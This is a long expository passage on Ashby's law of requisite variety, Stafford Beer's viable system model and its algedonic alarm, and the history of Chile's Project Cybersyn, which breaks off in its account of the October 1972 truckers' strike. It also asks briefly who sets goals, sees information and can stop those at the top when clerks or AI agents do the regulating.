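# Project Cybersyn and the control of institutions run by AI

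## Cybernetics, variety and the viable system model

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. In feedback, information about a result returns to the system that produced it and changes what the system does next, as when a thermostat turns off the boiler once the room is warm. The field grew out of the Second World War. Medina (2013) recounts in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues Julian Bigelow and Arturo Rosenblueth worked on anti-aircraft guns that could aim at where a plane was going to be, and that their theory of self-correction seemed to fit living things as well as guns. Within a few years people were applying it to brains, economies and firms.

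Stafford Beer (1926–2002) applied cybernetics to management. He was an Englishman without a degree who ran operational research, the mathematical study of how to organise work, at United Steel in Sheffield. He read Wiener's book in 1950, and it had a lasting influence on him. Over about thirty years he developed the viable system model, which describes the five functions that any organisation needs in order to survive. Its largest trial was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's government used it between 1971 and 1973 to design Project Cybersyn, a computer and telex network for managing nationalised industry. The model rests on an idea, based on counting, that Beer took from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

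### Variety and Ashby's law

The variety of a system is the number of distinct states it can take. A light switch has a variety of 2, and a card drawn from a pack has a variety of 52. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) often measured variety in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of this number, so that the varieties of independent parts could be added instead of multiplied. The switch has a variety of 1 bit and the card about 5.7 bits. Variety also depends on which states the observer can distinguish. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close by can distinguish 64 signals, but one too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36.

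Ashby then set up a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row of a table, then R sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. R wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible whatever D does, and the question is how well R can do.

A building has a heater whose three settings add 0, 1 or 2 degrees, and the outside temperature can be any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12. When it is 1, 2 or 3 degrees outside, the caretaker can bring the inside to 3. When it is 4, 5 or 6, the caretaker can bring it to 6. In the same way, the caretaker can limit the indoor temperature to four values overall: 3, 6, 9 and 12. No choice of settings could limit it to three. On any one setting, each outside temperature produces a different indoor one, so a given indoor temperature can occur at most once per setting, or three times in all.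 Three indoor temperatures would therefore cover at most nine of the twelve cases.

The same reasoning works for any such table. With r disturbances and c responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below r/c, which here is 12/3 = 4. In logarithms, with V for variety, the bound becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the heater, that is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes again. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. The caretaker would need twelve settings to hold the building at a single temperature.

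The bound holds only if no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Thick walls would break this condition if they evened out the weather so that 1 and 2 degrees outside felt the same indoors, as did 3 and 4, and so on. Each outcome would then come up twice per setting, and the minimum would drop to 12/(2 × 3) = 2. In general, if each outcome repeats k times in a column, the right-hand side falls by log k. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn treat this as buffering. They point out that a popular stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, leaves out buffering and is not true in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated world of foods and poisons using only two moves, more random wandering or less.

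The bound is the smallest number of outcomes a regulator could achieve, and poorly chosen responses can leave more. Three heater settings that added 0, 20 and 40 degrees, for example, would leave the caretaker with twelve indoor temperatures. A regulator also needs information about the disturbance in time to respond. A thermostat reacts to a cold draught only after the room has cooled. Ashby showed that a regulator of this kind can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the temperature, the less information it receives about the disturbance. Managers who hear of trouble only through last month's results have the same problem.

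Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about rectangular tables, so no invention will overturn it, and it applies equally to a heater, a ministry or a computer program, provided that someone can say what the rows and columns are. Writing out the table for a real hospital would be hopeless, and, as the semaphore example showed, the answer would depend on who drew it up. In management the law mostly gives a reason to distrust certain schemes in advance. Ashby's own most famous application shows the limits of applying it. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", and added that the future would have to test whether this was true. This figure counts only the dictator, but a dictator with a party and a police force can also draw on other people's responses, though he then has to regulate the party and the police.

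### Filtering and multiplying

A manager nearly always has less variety than the situation. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) named two remedies, which can work together. Managers can attenuate the greater variety or amplify the lesser. A hospital does both. It attenuates variety when the triage nurse sorts patients into a handful of degrees of urgency, and when a monthly report reduces a ward to a dozen figures. A standing protocol amplifies the medical director's variety by letting any nurse start treating a suspected case of sepsis without calling anyone, so that one decision by the director leads to hundreds of separate responses at bedsides the director never visits.

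Each remedy can go wrong in its own way. A filter discards information, so its designer decides what the director will never hear about. Amplification needs an instruction that contains enough information to amplify. Beer gave a map reference as an example of such an instruction, and contrasted it with an order to cut all stocks or costs by 10 per cent.

More information is also no help to someone with few responses. Beer made this point to Ashby, a psychiatrist, using psychiatry as his example. He said that psychiatrists had a great many names for mental illnesses but little more than a handful of treatments, so careful diagnosis made little difference to how they treated a patient. Ashby was not entirely persuaded. He read his law as being about the capacity of channels to carry information, and doubted that one could simply compare managers' total variety with the world's. Beer thought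 that Ashby underrated his own discovery. Beer seems to be right about organisations, at least to the extent that a director who has perfect reports but no authority to hire anyone is not regulating the hospital.

### Five systems in one hospital

Beer's central claim is that five functions are necessary and sufficient for any organism or organisation to maintain an independent identity. He numbered them and drew them from the human nervous system, with a firm's subsidiaries corresponding to the limbs and organs and its directors to the cortex. He resented the suggestion that this was an analogy, as he held that brains and firms are two cases of the same structure.

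System 1 consists of an institution's operations, which in a hospital are the wards, operating theatres, maternity and the emergency department. These parts do what the hospital exists to do, and they mostly run themselves. The finance office is presumably outside System 1 however large it grows, because it treats no patients. In practice, sorting parts this way is hard. Espejo, who worked on the Chilean project, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that the team puzzled over whether a firm's finance department could count as System 1, and whether quality control belonged to System 1, 3 or 4. Beer's book did not settle these questions, so the team asked Beer or worked them out themselves.

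System 2 coordinates the units. Suppose the surgeons count on thirty free beds for Monday's operations, but the emergency department fills them over the weekend. Both are doing their jobs properly. The theatre timetable, the bed desk and the staff rota exist to reduce such conflicts. Beer quotes with approval a diagnosis that, without them, the units end up fighting each other for resources.

System 3, the chief operating officer and staff, controls present operations and divides money, nurses and beds between departments. They can see the whole hospital, which no department can. Surgery can see from a timetable that the Tuesday slot is taken, but only System 3 can decide that surgery should have fewer slots.

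System 4 deals with the outside world and the future, including an ageing population, a new drug or next year's budget. Pickering (2010), in *The Cybernetic Brain*, suspects that this was Beer's favourite part of the model. Beer wanted it to be a real room, modelled on a wartime operations room, where executives could turn knobs to try out decisions on a computer model and nobody could bring in paper. The staff of Systems 3 and 4 have to bargain. System 4's planners might propose moving hip replacements to day surgery. System 3's operations staff calculate that there are too few physiotherapists and refuse, so the planners propose a slower version. In Pickering's account, the two sides keep vetoing each other's proposals until they reach a plan both can accept.

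System 5 sets the purpose. In a hospital this is formally the board, which decides what kind of hospital it is and has the last word on the largest decisions. Beer had seen that directors, who have usually come up from System 3, feel uncomfortable when their only duty is to be wise. When something breaks, they tend to return to the work they know and stay there. If System 4 is also missing, the organisation becomes what Beer called a decerebrate cat, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan. A hospital has this problem when its chief executive spends all of January personally looking for beds.

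### Recursion, down to a ward and up to a health service

Recursion is the claim that each operating unit of a viable system has the same five functions as the whole. Every viable system contains others and sits inside a larger one. The stroke ward is one unit in the hospital's System 1 and has its own Systems 1 to 5. The hospital, in turn, is one unit in the System 1 of a national health service.

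| Function | Stroke ward | Hospital | Health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1: operations | Nurses and therapists treating patients | Wards, theatres, emergency department | Hospitals, family doctors, ambulances |
| System 2: coordination | Shift rota, handover sheet | Theatre timetable, bed desk | Transfer rules, shared patient records |
| System 3: control of the present | Charge nurse | Chief operating officer | Officials who divide the budget between hospitals |
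| System 4: planning | Senior staff preparing for new treatments | Strategy team | Forecasters of disease, staffing and cost |
| System 5: purpose | Senior staff deciding what the ward is for | Board | Minister and parliament |

The rows are functions and need not be jobs. On a ward the same two people may cover three of them before lunch.

Recursion is also how Beer satisfies Ashby's law of requisite variety. The hospital director could never have a response for every patient, and does not need one, because the wards absorb nearly all of that variety and pass up only what they cannot handle. The wards therefore need real freedom to act, whether or not the director values freedom. But Beer never used "autonomy" to mean complete freedom from interference. He called it "poppycock" when a company promised to leave a newly acquired business as it was, because joining a larger system always takes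 some variety away from the smaller one.

A ward's viability is open to question because it would not last a day without the hospital's electricity and pharmacy. Beer replied that nothing is viable without conditions, just as an astronaut is alive but needs a spacesuit. This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim of viability harder to test. Beer also granted that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary, and that each system belongs to any number of chains. A nurse, for example, is part of the ward, and also of a family, a profession and perhaps a union. Two competent analysts could therefore model the same hospital differently.

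Ashby's law is a theorem, whereas the five-part model is a generalisation from cases, and Beer accepted that nobody could prove it. He offered instead a long record of applications, from bakeries to shipping lines to governments, many of them his own consultancies. That record is weaker evidence than it looks if an organisation that survives counts as viable and one that fails counts as having had something wrong with one of its five systems. The model may still be a good checklist, since a hospital with no System 2 is in trouble whether or not the model can be proved.

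### The algedonic signal

Ordinary reports move up an organization slowly and lose detail at each level. A hospital board, for example, learns of a ward's terrible week the next quarter, averaged with other wards' good weeks. Beer's remedy was the algedonic signal (from the Greek for pain and pleasure), an alarm that bypasses the normal reporting chain when a unit has not fixed a serious problem in time.

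Beer's method of measuring performance starts from three figures for each unit. Actuality is what the unit manages now. Capability is what it could manage now, with the same resources, if it worked at it. Potentiality is what it could do if it developed its resources and removed whatever is holding it back. For example, a hospital's operating theatres might perform 40 operations a week, be capable of 50, and have the potential for 80 with another anaesthetist and a better recovery room. Beer defined productivity as actuality divided by capability (40/50 = 0.8) and latency as capability divided by potentiality (50/80 = 0.625). Multiplying the two gives performance (0.5). Because these ratios have no units, a manager can use them to compare an operating theatre with the laundry.

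While a ratio stays inside its agreed range, managers above the unit receive no report of it. If it leaves the range, the people in charge of the unit have a set time to correct it before an alarm goes to System 3. The managers there check the alarm against their own picture of the hospital and decide whether to pass it to System 4 and possibly on to System 5. Beer wanted the alarm to arrive with flashing red lights and bells. If the hospital lacks the means to solve a problem, the alarm can go further, to the health service. A sudden rise in a ratio can be reported the same way, since it may mean that someone has found a better method worth copying.

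The signal carries almost no information beyond the fact that something is wrong, and where. This is useful because such a simple message is hard to garble or bury in a report. But people chose the ratio, the range and the time limit, and the filter is in System 3, quite possibly in the office whose staffing decision caused the problem. The ratios also do not cover everything, so a nurse who thinks that the ward has become dangerous while its figures look normal has no way to trigger the signal.

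### What the model leaves open

According to Beer, an organisation can survive and keep its identity as the world around it changes if the five functions are present and properly connected. He did not show that the organisation's purpose is good or that the people at the top have any right to be there. Pickering observes that the model's only goal is adaptation. A protection racket also has to schedule its collections and prepare for a new police chief, and it too can be viable. Critics have made the separate, stronger charge that the model is authoritarian.

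Ashby acknowledged the same gap. Throughout his book he assumed that someone outside had already decided which outcomes were acceptable. He also considered adding a third player, a controller C, who chooses the target outcome and whom the regulator must obey. If the regulator is perfect, C gets the chosen outcome whatever the disturbance, so better regulation gives more power to whoever sets the target.

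Beer faced the question of who that is more than once. He said the worst confusion of his professional life was over the purpose of a health system, which had as many answers as there were interests involved. When he explained the model in Chile, he meant System 5 to be the president, but Allende told him it was the people. Beer loved that story and often retold it. A presidency can also fall to "a gang of thugs", as Beer remarked and as happened in Chile in 1973, and the model's diagram would not show the change.

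Three questions apply to any organisation of this kind, whether clerks, a telex network or AI agents (AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little human direction) do the regulating. The first is who sets the goals. The second is who sees the information and can act on it, which includes how the filters are designed and who has the authority to respond. The third is who can correct or stop those at the top. In Beer's diagram, only the next level up can do this, and a national government has no management above it. It may have courts, elections, unions and newspapers, but none of these is among the five functions. Beer told readers who worried about people caught in an oppressive system that those people should get out if they could. He added that their leaving would make no difference to the viable system unless they were hard to replace.

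## Project Cybersyn in Chile: the design and what was built

Salvador Allende's election as president of Chile in 1970 gave Beer the chance to try the model on a national economy. Allende, a socialist who had trained as a pathologist, won by a margin of 1.3 per cent. He led Popular Unity, a coalition of left-wing parties, and promised to make Chile socialist by legal means while keeping elections and a free press. Most of the coalition expected the country's other institutions to change once the state owned the main industries.

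Nationalisation soon went beyond the government's plan. By the end of 1971 the government had taken control of more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the twenty largest companies in Chile, according to Medina's *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015). Workers had often seized factories before the government acted, even when Allende did not want them to. Fewer than a quarter of the firms the state expropriated in his first year had been on the government's list. The opposition Christian Democrats accused the government of abusing a Depression-era law against plant closures and wanted Congress to vote on every further takeover.

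The government sent each firm an interventor, an appointed manager who replaced the old one. The coalition's parties took equal shares of these posts, whether or not each had enough capable people to fill them. Many interventors were competent, but some knew nothing about the business and some were corrupt. The Communists complained that certain interventors had the same sort of house and car as the previous manager. In some factories, workers would not take orders from a manager of another party, and the dispute had to go through a series of party meetings. CORFO, the state development corporation that ran the nationalised industries, therefore had many factories it had not planned for, under managers of very uneven quality. National economic statistics also took about six months to collect.

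Fernando Flores, aged 28, was CORFO's general technical manager and was responsible for the daily regulation of these factories. As a student he had worked in Santiago for Beer's consulting company, SIGMA, and had read Beer's books. On 13 July 1971 he wrote to Beer that he could now apply cybernetic ideas to management on a national scale, and asked for advice. Beer answered that he would give up any of his retainer contracts to work on it. They met in London a month later. Flores spoke little English and Beer no Spanish, so they talked in a mixture of French, English and Latin. Beer reached Santiago in November. Over the next two years he made eleven visits of about two weeks each, at $500 a day.

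Medina interviewed Beer, Flores and many of their colleagues between 2001 and 2003, and the *Journal of Latin American Studies* published her history of the project in 2006. Her account shows that Allende had aims that were hard to combine. He told Beer that the system must be decentralising, open to worker participation, and anti-bureaucratic, but he also told an interviewer that his government would always favour a centralised economy and that companies would have to conform to its plans.

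### The four parts

The team had very little hardware. Chile had about fifty computers, and the state computing agency, ECOM, could spare time on only one of its four mainframes. The project began on an IBM machine and moved to a less busy Burroughs machine when results started taking more than two days. The team found an existing telex network for communications, made up of teleprinters that exchange typed text, which had once been used to track satellites. It designed a four-part system around these resources and optimistically set October 1972 as the finishing date.

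Cybernet was the telex network, extended to reach every nationalised firm. Microwave links already joined Arica in the far north to Puerto Montt in the south, and radio carried messages on to Punta Arenas. Roberto Cañete, who ran Cybernet, sometimes won over reluctant factory managers by offering them a free telex machine. Some private owners then asked to join.

Cyberstride was a set of programs that processed the factories' figures and picked out the ones that needed attention. Consultants at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version. Isaquino Benadof, head of research and development at ECOM, led the Chilean team that revised it. The consultants also taught the Chileans to document their programs and number their punch cards, which the Chileans had not usually done.

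CHECO, short for Chilean Economy, was a simulator on which officials could test policies before adopting them. Ron Anderton built most of it in England, using software Jay Forrester had developed at MIT, while a team in Santiago checked his calculations. An early test against national statistics failed. Beer and his colleagues blamed the age of the statistics and took the failure as another reason to collect data faster. They may have been right, but a flaw in the model could also have caused the failure. By September 1972 the team had a tentative model of the whole economy, and Beer reported that nobody was eager to rely on its results.

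Senior officials would meet in the operations room to review all this information and make decisions. The room was hexagonal, with seven swivelling chairs in an inward-facing ring, an odd number so that votes could not tie. Slide projectors hidden behind the walls threw charts and factory diagrams onto screens. One wall listed urgent problems beside red lights, whose blinking rate showed how urgent each one was. The designers put large buttons in the armrests instead of keyboards because they assumed that the men in the chairs could not type. Beer wanted to remove the typist, whom he called "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He also hoped that workers' committees would use the room one day, though Medina points out that typists apparently did not count as workers. The buttons would have suited committee members with little schooling.

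### One reading from a cotton mill

The Yarur cotton mill in Santiago was one of the first factories that the team connected. Before a factory could send data, engineers from CORFO and INTEC, the state technological institute, visited it, drew a flowchart of its operations, and chose the few quantities that mattered most. Beer thought that managers would do worse with every detail of production than with a few well-chosen figures. The indicators were typically a source of energy, the main raw materials, and the share of the workforce present that day, which the team read as a measure of "social unease". Medina's dissertation, *The State Machine* (2005), gives five to seven indicators for each factory, her 2006 article gives about five, and her 2015 essay gives ten to twelve.

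Suppose the mill spins 8 tonnes of yarn on a Tuesday, and the engineers have put its capability at 10. Once a day, someone in the manager's office types the figure into the telex. The figure prints out in a control room at CORFO's headquarters, where a clerk punches it onto a card and feeds it into the mainframe. Cyberstride divides 8 by 10 to get 0.8, the ratio Beer defined as productivity. It then compares the ratio with the range the engineers consider normal and with the mill's earlier readings. If nothing looks unusual, the program leaves the reading out of its reports.

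Checking a ratio against its normal range doesn't show whether a change will last. A fall to 0.6 might be caused by a power cut that lasted one afternoon or by a broken machine for which nobody in Chile has the parts, and both produce the same figure on the first day. Conventional forecasting methods handle both cases badly because they rely on an average of recent readings. Their forecasts stay too low for days after a brief fall and too high for days after the start of a lasting one.

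Cyberstride used a forecasting method that the statisticians Harrison and Stevens had published in 1971. The method assigns probabilities to four possible explanations for a reading: ordinary variation, a transient that will be gone the next day, a shift in the level of the series, or a change in its slope, so that it has begun to climb or sink. Every new reading revises all four probabilities by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

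Some invented figures show how the method separates a blip from a lasting change. Suppose that sudden falls at the mill turn out to be passing faults five times as often as lasting ones, so that after Tuesday's low reading the odds are 5 to 1 on a blip. Suppose also that the next reading is low 95 times in 100 after a lasting fall, but only 5 times in 100 after a blip, when a second fault happens to follow the first. If Wednesday's reading is low as well, the comparison becomes:

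blip : lasting change = 5 × 0.05 : 1 × 0.95 = 0.25 : 0.95

The probability of a lasting change has risen from 17 per cent to 79 per cent. A third low reading would raise it to almost 99 per cent. If Wednesday's reading had been normal, the odds in favour of a blip would have risen to 95 to 1, and everyone could have ignored it.

The method also estimates how fast a series is falling, which helps detect slower trouble. A ratio that loses 0.01 a day can stay inside its range for weeks, but its slope could in principle have warned CORFO before the mill was in difficulty. In both cases, a few extra readings are needed to identify the change with confidence. Collecting them takes a few days with daily telexes and would take a few months with monthly returns. This was the best technical argument for the telex network, and it does not depend on Beer's model.

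### False alarms and the time to recover

When a reading was abnormal, the program produced a warning, Cybersyn's version of the algedonic signal. In the design, the warning went at first only to the interventor of the firm concerned, who had a fixed time to deal with the problem. If the problem remained after that, the Cyberstride team would tell the sector committee at CORFO, which for the mill was the textile committee. A problem that the committee could not solve would go to CORFO's general management, then to a meeting of senior officials in the operations room, and finally to the head of CORFO.

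The length of that fixed time determined how much autonomy a firm had. With ten days, the Yarur mill could have stopped a production line, argued about the problem and tried two repairs without CORFO hearing of it. With no time, CORFO would have seen the alarm at the same moment as the interventor, and the mill would have been little more than a CORFO department. Beer called choosing this number "designing freedom". He believed that the right number would give each firm as much freedom as the whole system could bear. But engineers from CORFO and INTEC chose it, so the staff of a firm's superiors decided how much freedom the firm had.

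The recovery time also protected CORFO from the filter's false alarms. With 100 firms and 5 indicators each, the computer receives 500 readings a round. If every factory is running normally and the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of readings, it produces 5 false alarms. At 5 per cent it produces 25, or 125 in a five-day week, and somebody has to look into each of them. Wider ranges would reduce the false alarms but miss more real trouble. Using ten indicators per firm would double the totals. By the coup in September 1973, the state had full or majority control of about 420 firms. Medina estimates that monitoring them all would have required slightly under 3,000 readings. The filter would then produce about 30 false alarms a round at an error rate of 1 per cent and 150 at 5 per cent.

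Most of these false alarms would never have reached a sector committee. If an alarm went up to the committee only after the same indicator had been abnormal for three rounds running, and false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row at the 5 per cent rate would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125. Over 500 readings, that is about 0.06 a round, or one false alarm every 16 rounds instead of 25 every round. The true figure would be higher, because a badly set range would keep causing false alarms until someone corrected it. Even so, the delay would have left nearly all the checking to the interventor, who could inspect the machine in person. But a real emergency beyond the interventor's powers would also have waited three rounds before anyone with more resources heard of it.

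### What actually ran

Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972. Beer telexed Anderton that it had been impossible and they had done it. The team planned to connect thirty enterprises by August. By May 1973, eighteen months after Beer's first visit, the system included more than 100 nationalised industries, 26.7 per cent of the total, which brought in half of the sector's revenue. Allende gave these figures in his message to Congress, and Medina adds that the firms were part of the system only "to some degree". Even so, this was quick progress for a project with one borrowed mainframe.

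The system was never as fast as Beer's early reports suggested. He described real-time control, but each firm could send figures only once a day, and the staff spent much of their effort reminding managers to send them. Espejo, the project's Chilean director, recalls that data and reports ran a few days late, which the team called "almost real time". That was still far better than six months. Until the coup, CORFO staff compiled the telexed figures into a daily report on production and transport, which someone carried by hand to the presidential palace.

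That report came from the telex network, the only one of the four parts the government used regularly, most famously during the strike of October 1972. CHECO remained an experiment. The team finished a prototype of the operations room at the end of December 1972, after trouble finding a site and late deliveries from England, but the room could do very little and never went into operation. Several people remember that the first time Allende sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button, the whole electrical system shorted. Allende kept backing the project, and three days before the coup he asked the team to move the room into the palace.

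The room might have disappointed him even if it had worked. Critics have said that it had plenty of screens but no equipment for sending decisions out. Espejo partly concedes this and attributes it to the rush of the last months.

Benadof's memory of the daily routine raises the most serious doubt about the design. He told Medina that his office received the firms' figures every afternoon, ran them through the mainframe and sent the results to the telex control room at CORFO, without notifying the interventors. On this account, CORFO learned of a problem as soon as anyone did, so the recovery time gave the interventors no protection. This is one man's recollection after thirty years, and practice may have varied from one firm or month to another. Espejo writes only that exception reports went to "the appropriate decision makers", which could describe either arrangement. But Benadof ran the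 Chilean programming team, so he was well placed to know where the printouts went, and he had no obvious reason to invent a detail that makes the project look worse.

This could have happened without anyone deciding against local autonomy. The control room was in the same building as the officials who wanted the results, whereas telling a hundred interventors separately, and then waiting, meant extra work every day. The planned copies of the management structure inside each plant, enterprise and sector were never created either. Most state enterprises had no planning staff to serve as System 4, and only CORFO's own level had anything like the complete set of systems that Beer's model required.

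### The workers and the engineers

In December 1972 Beer wrote that the answer to the danger of technocracy was for workers to run the system themselves, with help from scientists. He thought nobody was better qualified to model a plant than someone who had spent his life working in it. He wanted a simple operations room in every factory, with a blackboard instead of projectors. Herman Schwember, another member of the team, drew a version of the viable system model with a worker in both System 1 and System 5, the bottom and top levels. A suggestion in the project's notes was to hand out empanadas to get workers' attention at presentations.

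The government drew up separate rules for worker participation with the national labour federation in June 1971. Each state enterprise was to have an administrative council with real power, made up of five workers and six government representatives, including the interventor. In practice, workers often had the majority because government representatives missed meetings. Elected committees on the shop floor could make suggestions. By June 1972, 76 per cent of public enterprises had some form of this structure, but it did not extend above the enterprise. Workers pushed for seats on CORFO's sector committees and got little support from the government. Those committees were to receive Cybersyn's alarms once an interventor's time had run out, so workers had no place at the level where outsiders would start to intervene in their factory.

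The engineers had instructions to model the factories with workers' committees, but Medina found that they were often condescending towards the workers, or ignored them and dealt with the management. They presented the project as technical and left out its politics, partly to avoid labour disputes. Tomás Kohn of INTEC, who modelled many of the textile mills, admitted in a letter to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a manager who was moved by the central idea, and that few of his own colleagues could explain it. He called the result "not even a halfway revolution" and wrote that people accepted the work so long as it gave them tools for managing in the traditional way.

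Medina examined the Yarur mill closely because its workforce seemed more likely than any other in Chile to ask for Cybersyn's tools. It was the first factory that workers had seized to bring it into the public sector. It had about three thousand workers, its own computing division, and technical staff with a history of organising. Its general assembly had once rejected the annual financial report as too technical and too political, and demanded a version that people could understand. Yet Patricio Taulis, the interventor in charge of the mill's finances, said that the system was "absolutely unknown" among the workers. He had sent all the figures to CORFO himself, perhaps with some help from an assistant. The mill's general manager did not remember the system. Kohn's description of his visits is consistent with these accounts, since he went first to the interventor and then to the engineering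 side of the company.

A little evidence points the other way. A 1973 CORFO report described two firms, INSA and Muebles Easton, where choosing the indicators had led managers and workers into wider discussions of how the firm was organised. CORFO was reporting on its own project, but still concluded that there was much more to do. At MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, employees used the indicators to work out bonuses, and the interventor, Raimundo Beca, who was also the director of ECOM, thought the figures motivated them. The factory stopped all work on Cybersyn when he left.

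The team had also prepared training courses for workers, but the coup came before these could have much effect. Nobody knows what a few more years would have done. At Yarur, though, the engineers visited during 1972 without telling the workers that the system existed, and more time alone would not have fixed that.

### Cyberfolk

Beer's thinking soon went beyond factories. In March 1972 he wrote a paper on Project Cyberfolk, or the People's Project, which proposed putting meters in a representative sample of Chilean homes. While a politician spoke on television, people at home would turn the meter to show how pleased or displeased they were, and the combined result would reach the government or the studio immediately. Beer said little about how the signals would travel. He worked on the idea with CEREN, a Chilean research centre.

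Beer hoped that a government that could see public displeasure immediately would respond to it, whereas one that found out late might resort to repression. By December 1972 he had redrawn his whole scheme so that it began with the Chilean people and ended with the economics ministry, and Cybersyn was one input among others. Some of his Chilean colleagues, who often called him a genius, also told him his plans were politically unrealistic.

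Cyberfolk's household meters would have let people judge those above them, which the rest of Cybersyn did not. Factories sent up figures that CORFO's engineers had chosen, and CORFO decided what to do about them. A mill worker with a low opinion of the textile committee could not express it through Cyberstride. But the meters would have allowed only a very limited judgement. Viewers could have reacted only to what the government or the broadcaster chose to show. They could have signalled that they disliked a speech on food prices, but not said why or proposed anything else. A minister who saw the needle swing to displeasure would also have been free to carry on, as Medina's comparison with the focus groups that now monitor political speeches suggests. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one, but the meters could only have shown Allende that he was unpopular, possibly a little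 sooner than he would otherwise have learned it.

### Medina's five lessons

More than forty years later, Medina argued that Cybersyn was an early case of algorithmic regulation. The publisher Tim O'Reilly had used this term in 2013 for a four-step way of governing. Officials choose an outcome, measure in real time whether they are getting it, use algorithms to adjust what the government does, and check from time to time that the algorithms still work. Chile had a target of higher industrial production, the measurements, and a program that raised alarms, but it had little chance to check whether the algorithms were right.

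Cybersyn resembles present systems in that a small group chose what to measure and used software to select which results deserved attention. The comparison is weaker when it comes to acting on those results. Cyberstride could draw a person's attention to the Yarur mill, but only a person could change anything there, whereas many present systems make changes without waiting for a person. Medina drew five lessons from the case but acknowledged that parts of her argument were speculative because the project ended so early. She also chose to look for what was useful in the project and leave criticism for later work.

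Medina's first lesson is that the state matters, because a government can make engineers design for people whom the market would overlook. Allende's government was committed to employment and worker participation, which gave Beer room to imagine computers that strengthened workers. At the time, the labour scholar Harry Braverman was finding that computers in American workplaces made jobs more routine and easier to monitor. The record shows that the Chilean state paid for the project and shaped its designers' hopes, but not that workers gained much. Pedro Guglielmetti, who headed the joint committee of government and unions on participation, said that senior officials "from Allende down" did not treat participation as vital. Medina adds that workers who put their knowledge into software might later have lost power as a result, especially under a different government.

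The case for older technology is much stronger. American computer companies were pulling back from Chile, and the Nixon administration was restricting the country's access to imports. The team made do with several hundred telex machines, one ordinary mainframe and some slide projectors. Cybersyn also needed relatively little data. It would have used fewer than three thousand variables for all of Chile's state industry, whereas the network of thousands of computer centres proposed by Soviet planners would have had to handle about fifty million. The telex network worked, and the government depended on it. However, much of its value came from people sending one another messages, which required neither a mainframe nor forecasting, so it is only weak evidence for the benefits of combining telex with a computer.

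The lesson about privacy has the least support in the record. Medina argues that Cybersyn protected factories from an overbearing state in two ways. The government saw only ten or twelve figures from each factory, and it could step in only after the interventor had failed to fix a problem in time. But Benadof remembered people bypassing the second protection, as Medina's own earlier article reports. The limit on figures was real, but it came largely from what people could type and what the computer could process. Medina recognises that this kind of protection has gone, and concludes that designers must now choose to collect less. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on the history of Cybersyn. The limit also mainly protected a factory's independence from CORFO, more than workers' privacy, since one of the few figures sent to Santiago was the number of absent workers.

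Medina's fourth lesson is that people should be able to open the black box, meaning that those affected by an algorithm should understand how it works and have some control over it. In theory, she says, if workers had built the factory models, they would have known what the computer was monitoring and why their mill had set off an alarm. At Yarur the workers could not question the choice of indicators or the recovery time, because nobody had told them that these existed. Since the workers had not built the models, the case does not show whether Beer's remedy would have worked.

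Finally, Medina urges designers to think about the whole organisation, including its people, before gadgets. Beer complained throughout that everyone saw Cybersyn as a room, some telex machines and a set of programs, when he meant to change how Chile managed its industry. He was largely right. Managers took the free telex, Kohn's colleagues built their models, and relations between managers and workers stayed much the same. But understanding the organisation better would not have been enough. Cybersyn's models described materials, energy and output, while by 1973 Chile's factories were suffering from inflation, hoarding, strikes and hostile American policy. Flores, by then a minister, had concluded that technology could help only to a limited extent with any of these problems, and he moved Kohn and another of the project's engineers to the finance ministry.

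## The October 1972 strike: coordination without the strikers

In October 1972 much of Chile's private transport stopped when an independent truckers' association with 40,000 members went on strike to prevent the government from creating a state-owned counterpart. Shopkeepers, bank clerks, professional associations and some student and peasant groups joined in. Medina traces the strike to the gremialista movement, which had begun as a protest against nationalisation. Many of the strikers were owners, who withheld trucks and shops as well as their own labour. This gave them a great deal of leverage in a country more than 5,000 kilometres long. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that the strike was meant to halt the economy and create the conditions for a coup.

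Chile was badly placed to withstand this. Between 1962 and 1969 the United States gave Chile more than a billion dollars in aid, more than it gave any other country in Latin America, hoping that better living standards would keep the poor from communism. After Allende's election, the United States reduced that aid and used its influence to cut off credit from other governments, international lenders and private banks. It also kept him from renegotiating the debt he had inherited, and it paid opposition parties and newspapers. Allende's policies had added to the shortages, because wages rose faster than factories could produce goods. In a survey that the magazine *Ercilla* published a month before the strike, 99 per cent of upper-class Chileans and 77 per cent of the middle class said that essential goods were hard to find.

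### Twenty telex machines and 200 trucks

Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO, where senior officials and members of the Cybersyn team read messages from across the country. To collect these messages, the government extended the telex network beyond the factories. Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day and said of the twenty machines clacking at once that "the noise was indescribable". From the messages, officials learned which roads the strikers had blocked, where the government's trucks were, and who was short of fuel or raw materials. If, say, a bakery in one town was out of flour and a mill in another had flour but no transport, officials could look for a truck near the mill and an open road between the two.

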